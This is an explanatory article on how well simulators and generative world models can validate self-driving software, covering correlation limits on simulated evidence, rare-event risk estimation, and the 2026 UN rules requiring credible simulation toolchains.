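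*Sim2Val* (2025) used a wider variety of events from road tests of a driving policy, including intersections, bends and stops. For each event, the researchers replayed two seconds of the recording and then let the policy drive for eight seconds in closed-loop simulation. They compared the simulation with the road test on measures such as how well the car kept to the middle of its lane and how far it was from the nearest road user after ten seconds. The simulated and real results were highly correlated.

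*Sim2Val* also offers a way to combine the two kinds of evidence. Suppose a company has n real drives, each with a simulated copy, and k further drives in simulation only. The real drives show by how much the simulator is wrong on average, and the company uses this to correct the estimate from all the simulated ones. In the standard version of this method, the uncertainty of the corrected estimate, expressed as a variance, is

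(σ² / n) × (1 − ρ² k / (n + k))

where σ² is the variance of the real results and ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. If ρ is zero, the simulation contributes nothing. If ρ² is 0.568, as it was for one comparison in *Sim2Val*, even unlimited simulation only reduces the variance to 43% of its original value. That is worth as much as 2.3 times as many real drives. (The comparison used 565 intersection scenes from nuPlan, itself a simulation benchmark, so the figure doesn't describe a road test.)

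The formula limits how much simulated miles can add. If ρ² is 0.9, unlimited simulation is equivalent to ten times as many real drives, and if ρ² is 0.99, to a hundred times as many. Beyond a certain point, a company gains more by making its simulator's results match real driving more closely than by simulating another billion miles.

The result also depends on how a company measures agreement. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that older open-loop measures, such as the distance between a policy's planned path and the human driver's, had almost no correlation with scores in the closed-loop nuPlan simulator. The paper's own method, which also tests the policy from synthetic viewpoints around the recorded path, correlated strongly with those scores, but this again shows agreement with a simulator rather than with driving on the road.

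Overall failure rates can mislead as well. Suppose a company runs 1,000 scenarios both in simulation and on a test track, with these invented results:

| | Passes on the track | Fails on the track |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes in simulation** | 965 | 15 |
| **Fails in simulation** | 15 | 5 |

The failure rate is 2% both in the simulator and on the track, and the two tests agree in 97% of scenarios. But the simulator missed 15 of the 20 real failures, and 15 of the 20 failures it found were false alarms. A simulator that always reported a pass would agree with the track more often, in 98% of scenarios. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore call for shared benchmarks that include all four numbers and separate routine scenes from those where the car narrowly passes or fails.

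No driving world model appears to have published such a table. Among the generative simulators, Xiaomi's comparison of six versions of its policy with road tests comes closest. Waabi's paired drives measure how far the truck's movements differ, but they don't measure how often the simulator misses a failure. Companies may have these tables internally. Outsiders would struggle to make their own, since 80% of the studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed released no code, data or other material.

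A company would also have to repeat the comparison after changing the simulator. If Waymo rebuilt its World Model on a newer version of Genie, for example, the pictures might improve while the response to braking got worse, and the earlier results might no longer apply.

### Why are rare events the hardest?

The expected number of failures per mile is a sum over all the kinds of scenario s that a car can meet:

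risk = Σ fₛ pₛ

Here fₛ is how often the scenario occurs per mile, and pₛ is the probability that the car fails in that scenario. If a scenario occurs once every 10 million miles and the car fails in 10% of cases, that scenario causes one failure per 100 million miles.

A simulator can estimate how likely the car is to fail when a mattress falls off a lorry, but not how often mattresses fall. That frequency has to come from real driving, accident records or insurance claims. Even a generative model trained on real video can't supply it, because developers deliberately change the mixture, as NVIDIA did for OmniDreams.

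Even the failure probability depends on choices that engineers make outside the simulator. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, stopping in about 24 metres. If the engineers make a pedestrian step out and stand still at a random distance between 10 and 50 metres ahead, the car hits the pedestrian in about 34% of runs. If they choose distances between 20 and 60 metres, the same car in the same simulator hits the pedestrian in about 9%. Only with real data on where pedestrians step out can they tell which number is right.

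Waymo could roughly check both factors for an event that happens once in 10 million miles. Its cars would have met such an event about 27 times in the 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026. If they failed in three of those encounters, the true failure probability could be anywhere from about 2% to 29%. That range is wide, but it would be enough to show that a simulated failure rate of 60% was wrong.

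No such check is possible for an event that has never happened in those miles. The mileage shows, with 95% confidence, only that the event is rarer than about once in 90 million miles. Without any real encounters, the probability of failure when it does happen could be anything from zero to one. In the worst case, this one kind of event would cause about one failure per 90 million miles. If every failure killed someone, that would be about the same as the death rate Kalra and Paddock used for all American driving, and Waymo's mileage alone could not rule it out.

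Running more simulations does not remove this uncertainty. Suppose the car would really fail in 10% of encounters, but a flaw in the simulator makes the obstacle easier to detect and lowers the simulated failure rate to 5%. After 100 runs, the engineers have a rough estimate of 5%. After 10,000 runs, the estimate is precise to within about 0.4 percentage points, but it is still half the true rate.

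The sum also leaves out every scenario nobody has thought of. Lambertenghi and colleagues make the related point that tests designed to expose failures help find faults but don't show how often those faults will occur on the road.

Engineers can narrow the gap somewhat by checking a simulator on events that are similar to the rare one but more common. If it predicts how the software reacts to cardboard boxes, branches and traffic cones on the road, it will probably do fairly well with a mattress. They can also stage some dangers on a closed track with dummies, or combine a real truck with simulated traffic, as Waabi does. Tornadoes have no common equivalent and can't be staged on a track. Simulating one may still reveal that the software makes an obvious mistake, such as driving towards the tornado, but it can't produce a reliable failure rate.

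### What do regulators ask for?

WP.29, the United Nations forum that writes international vehicle regulations, adopted the first worldwide rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. They must also run an audited safety management system and report how their vehicles perform in service.

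The rules come in two forms because countries approve cars in different ways. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and these countries recognise each other's approvals. The parallel Global Technical Regulation takes effect when a country writes it into national law, and it also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

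Neither form relies on simulation alone. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposed Global Technical Regulation, lists virtual, track and real-world tests as parts of the required validation. Manufacturers must also ensure that their virtual tools "meet strict credibility criteria" (UN News, 2026). An amendment proposed two weeks before the vote, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require them to document the scope of every simulation toolchain and identify its limitations.

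An honest statement of a generative simulator's scope could be quite restrictive. ZYT's developers, for example, might have to write that their model learned almost entirely from dry weather and lower speeds. An assessor could then reasonably reject simulated evidence about motorway driving in the rain. Assessors' own tests would also be limited under a European Commission proposal from April 2026, which would let them confirm a manufacturer's claims with virtual tests only if the tests stay within what the toolchain can do.

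Lambertenghi and colleagues report that UN guidelines on testing methods, which preceded the new rules, recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones. Under the guidelines, manufacturers should justify using a simulator for scenarios outside those they have compared. The car-safety programme Euro NCAP also checks simulation models against physical tests, but its procedure can assume that the simulated car perceives everything perfectly. When it does, a good result is evidence about the car's braking and steering, but not about whether its cameras would detect a pedestrian in the rain.

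The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles already include criteria for judging the credibility of results from simulation toolchains, and a UN regulation on driver-assistance systems has an annex on the subject. But in July 2026, Oefinger and colleagues found that existing procedures are designed for conventional physics-based simulators, and that none exists for accrediting a fully generative one. A manufacturer using a generative simulator would therefore have to persuade an assessor case by case.

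The legal status of the UN rules also varies by country. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives late July 2026 as the expected date of entry into force and lists Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US as supporters, but support does not make the rules national law. At a meeting in January, the American representative announced only that the United States would publish the draft for public comment, while China's representative described a national regulation based on the draft, with more detailed provisions. Waymo's main market is the United States, where the adoption of the rules in Geneva did not by itself oblige the company to publish or submit evidence about its World Model.

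The international motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules, but in its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), advocacy director Stefano Ammirati described them as the beginning of an evolving framework, not "the definitive validation of this technology". Their effect will depend largely on how strictly assessors interpret "credible". The requirement will achieve little if assessors accept lifelike video and a high mileage total, but if they ask for paired tests that include real failures, manufacturers will have to produce the evidence that is not yet public.
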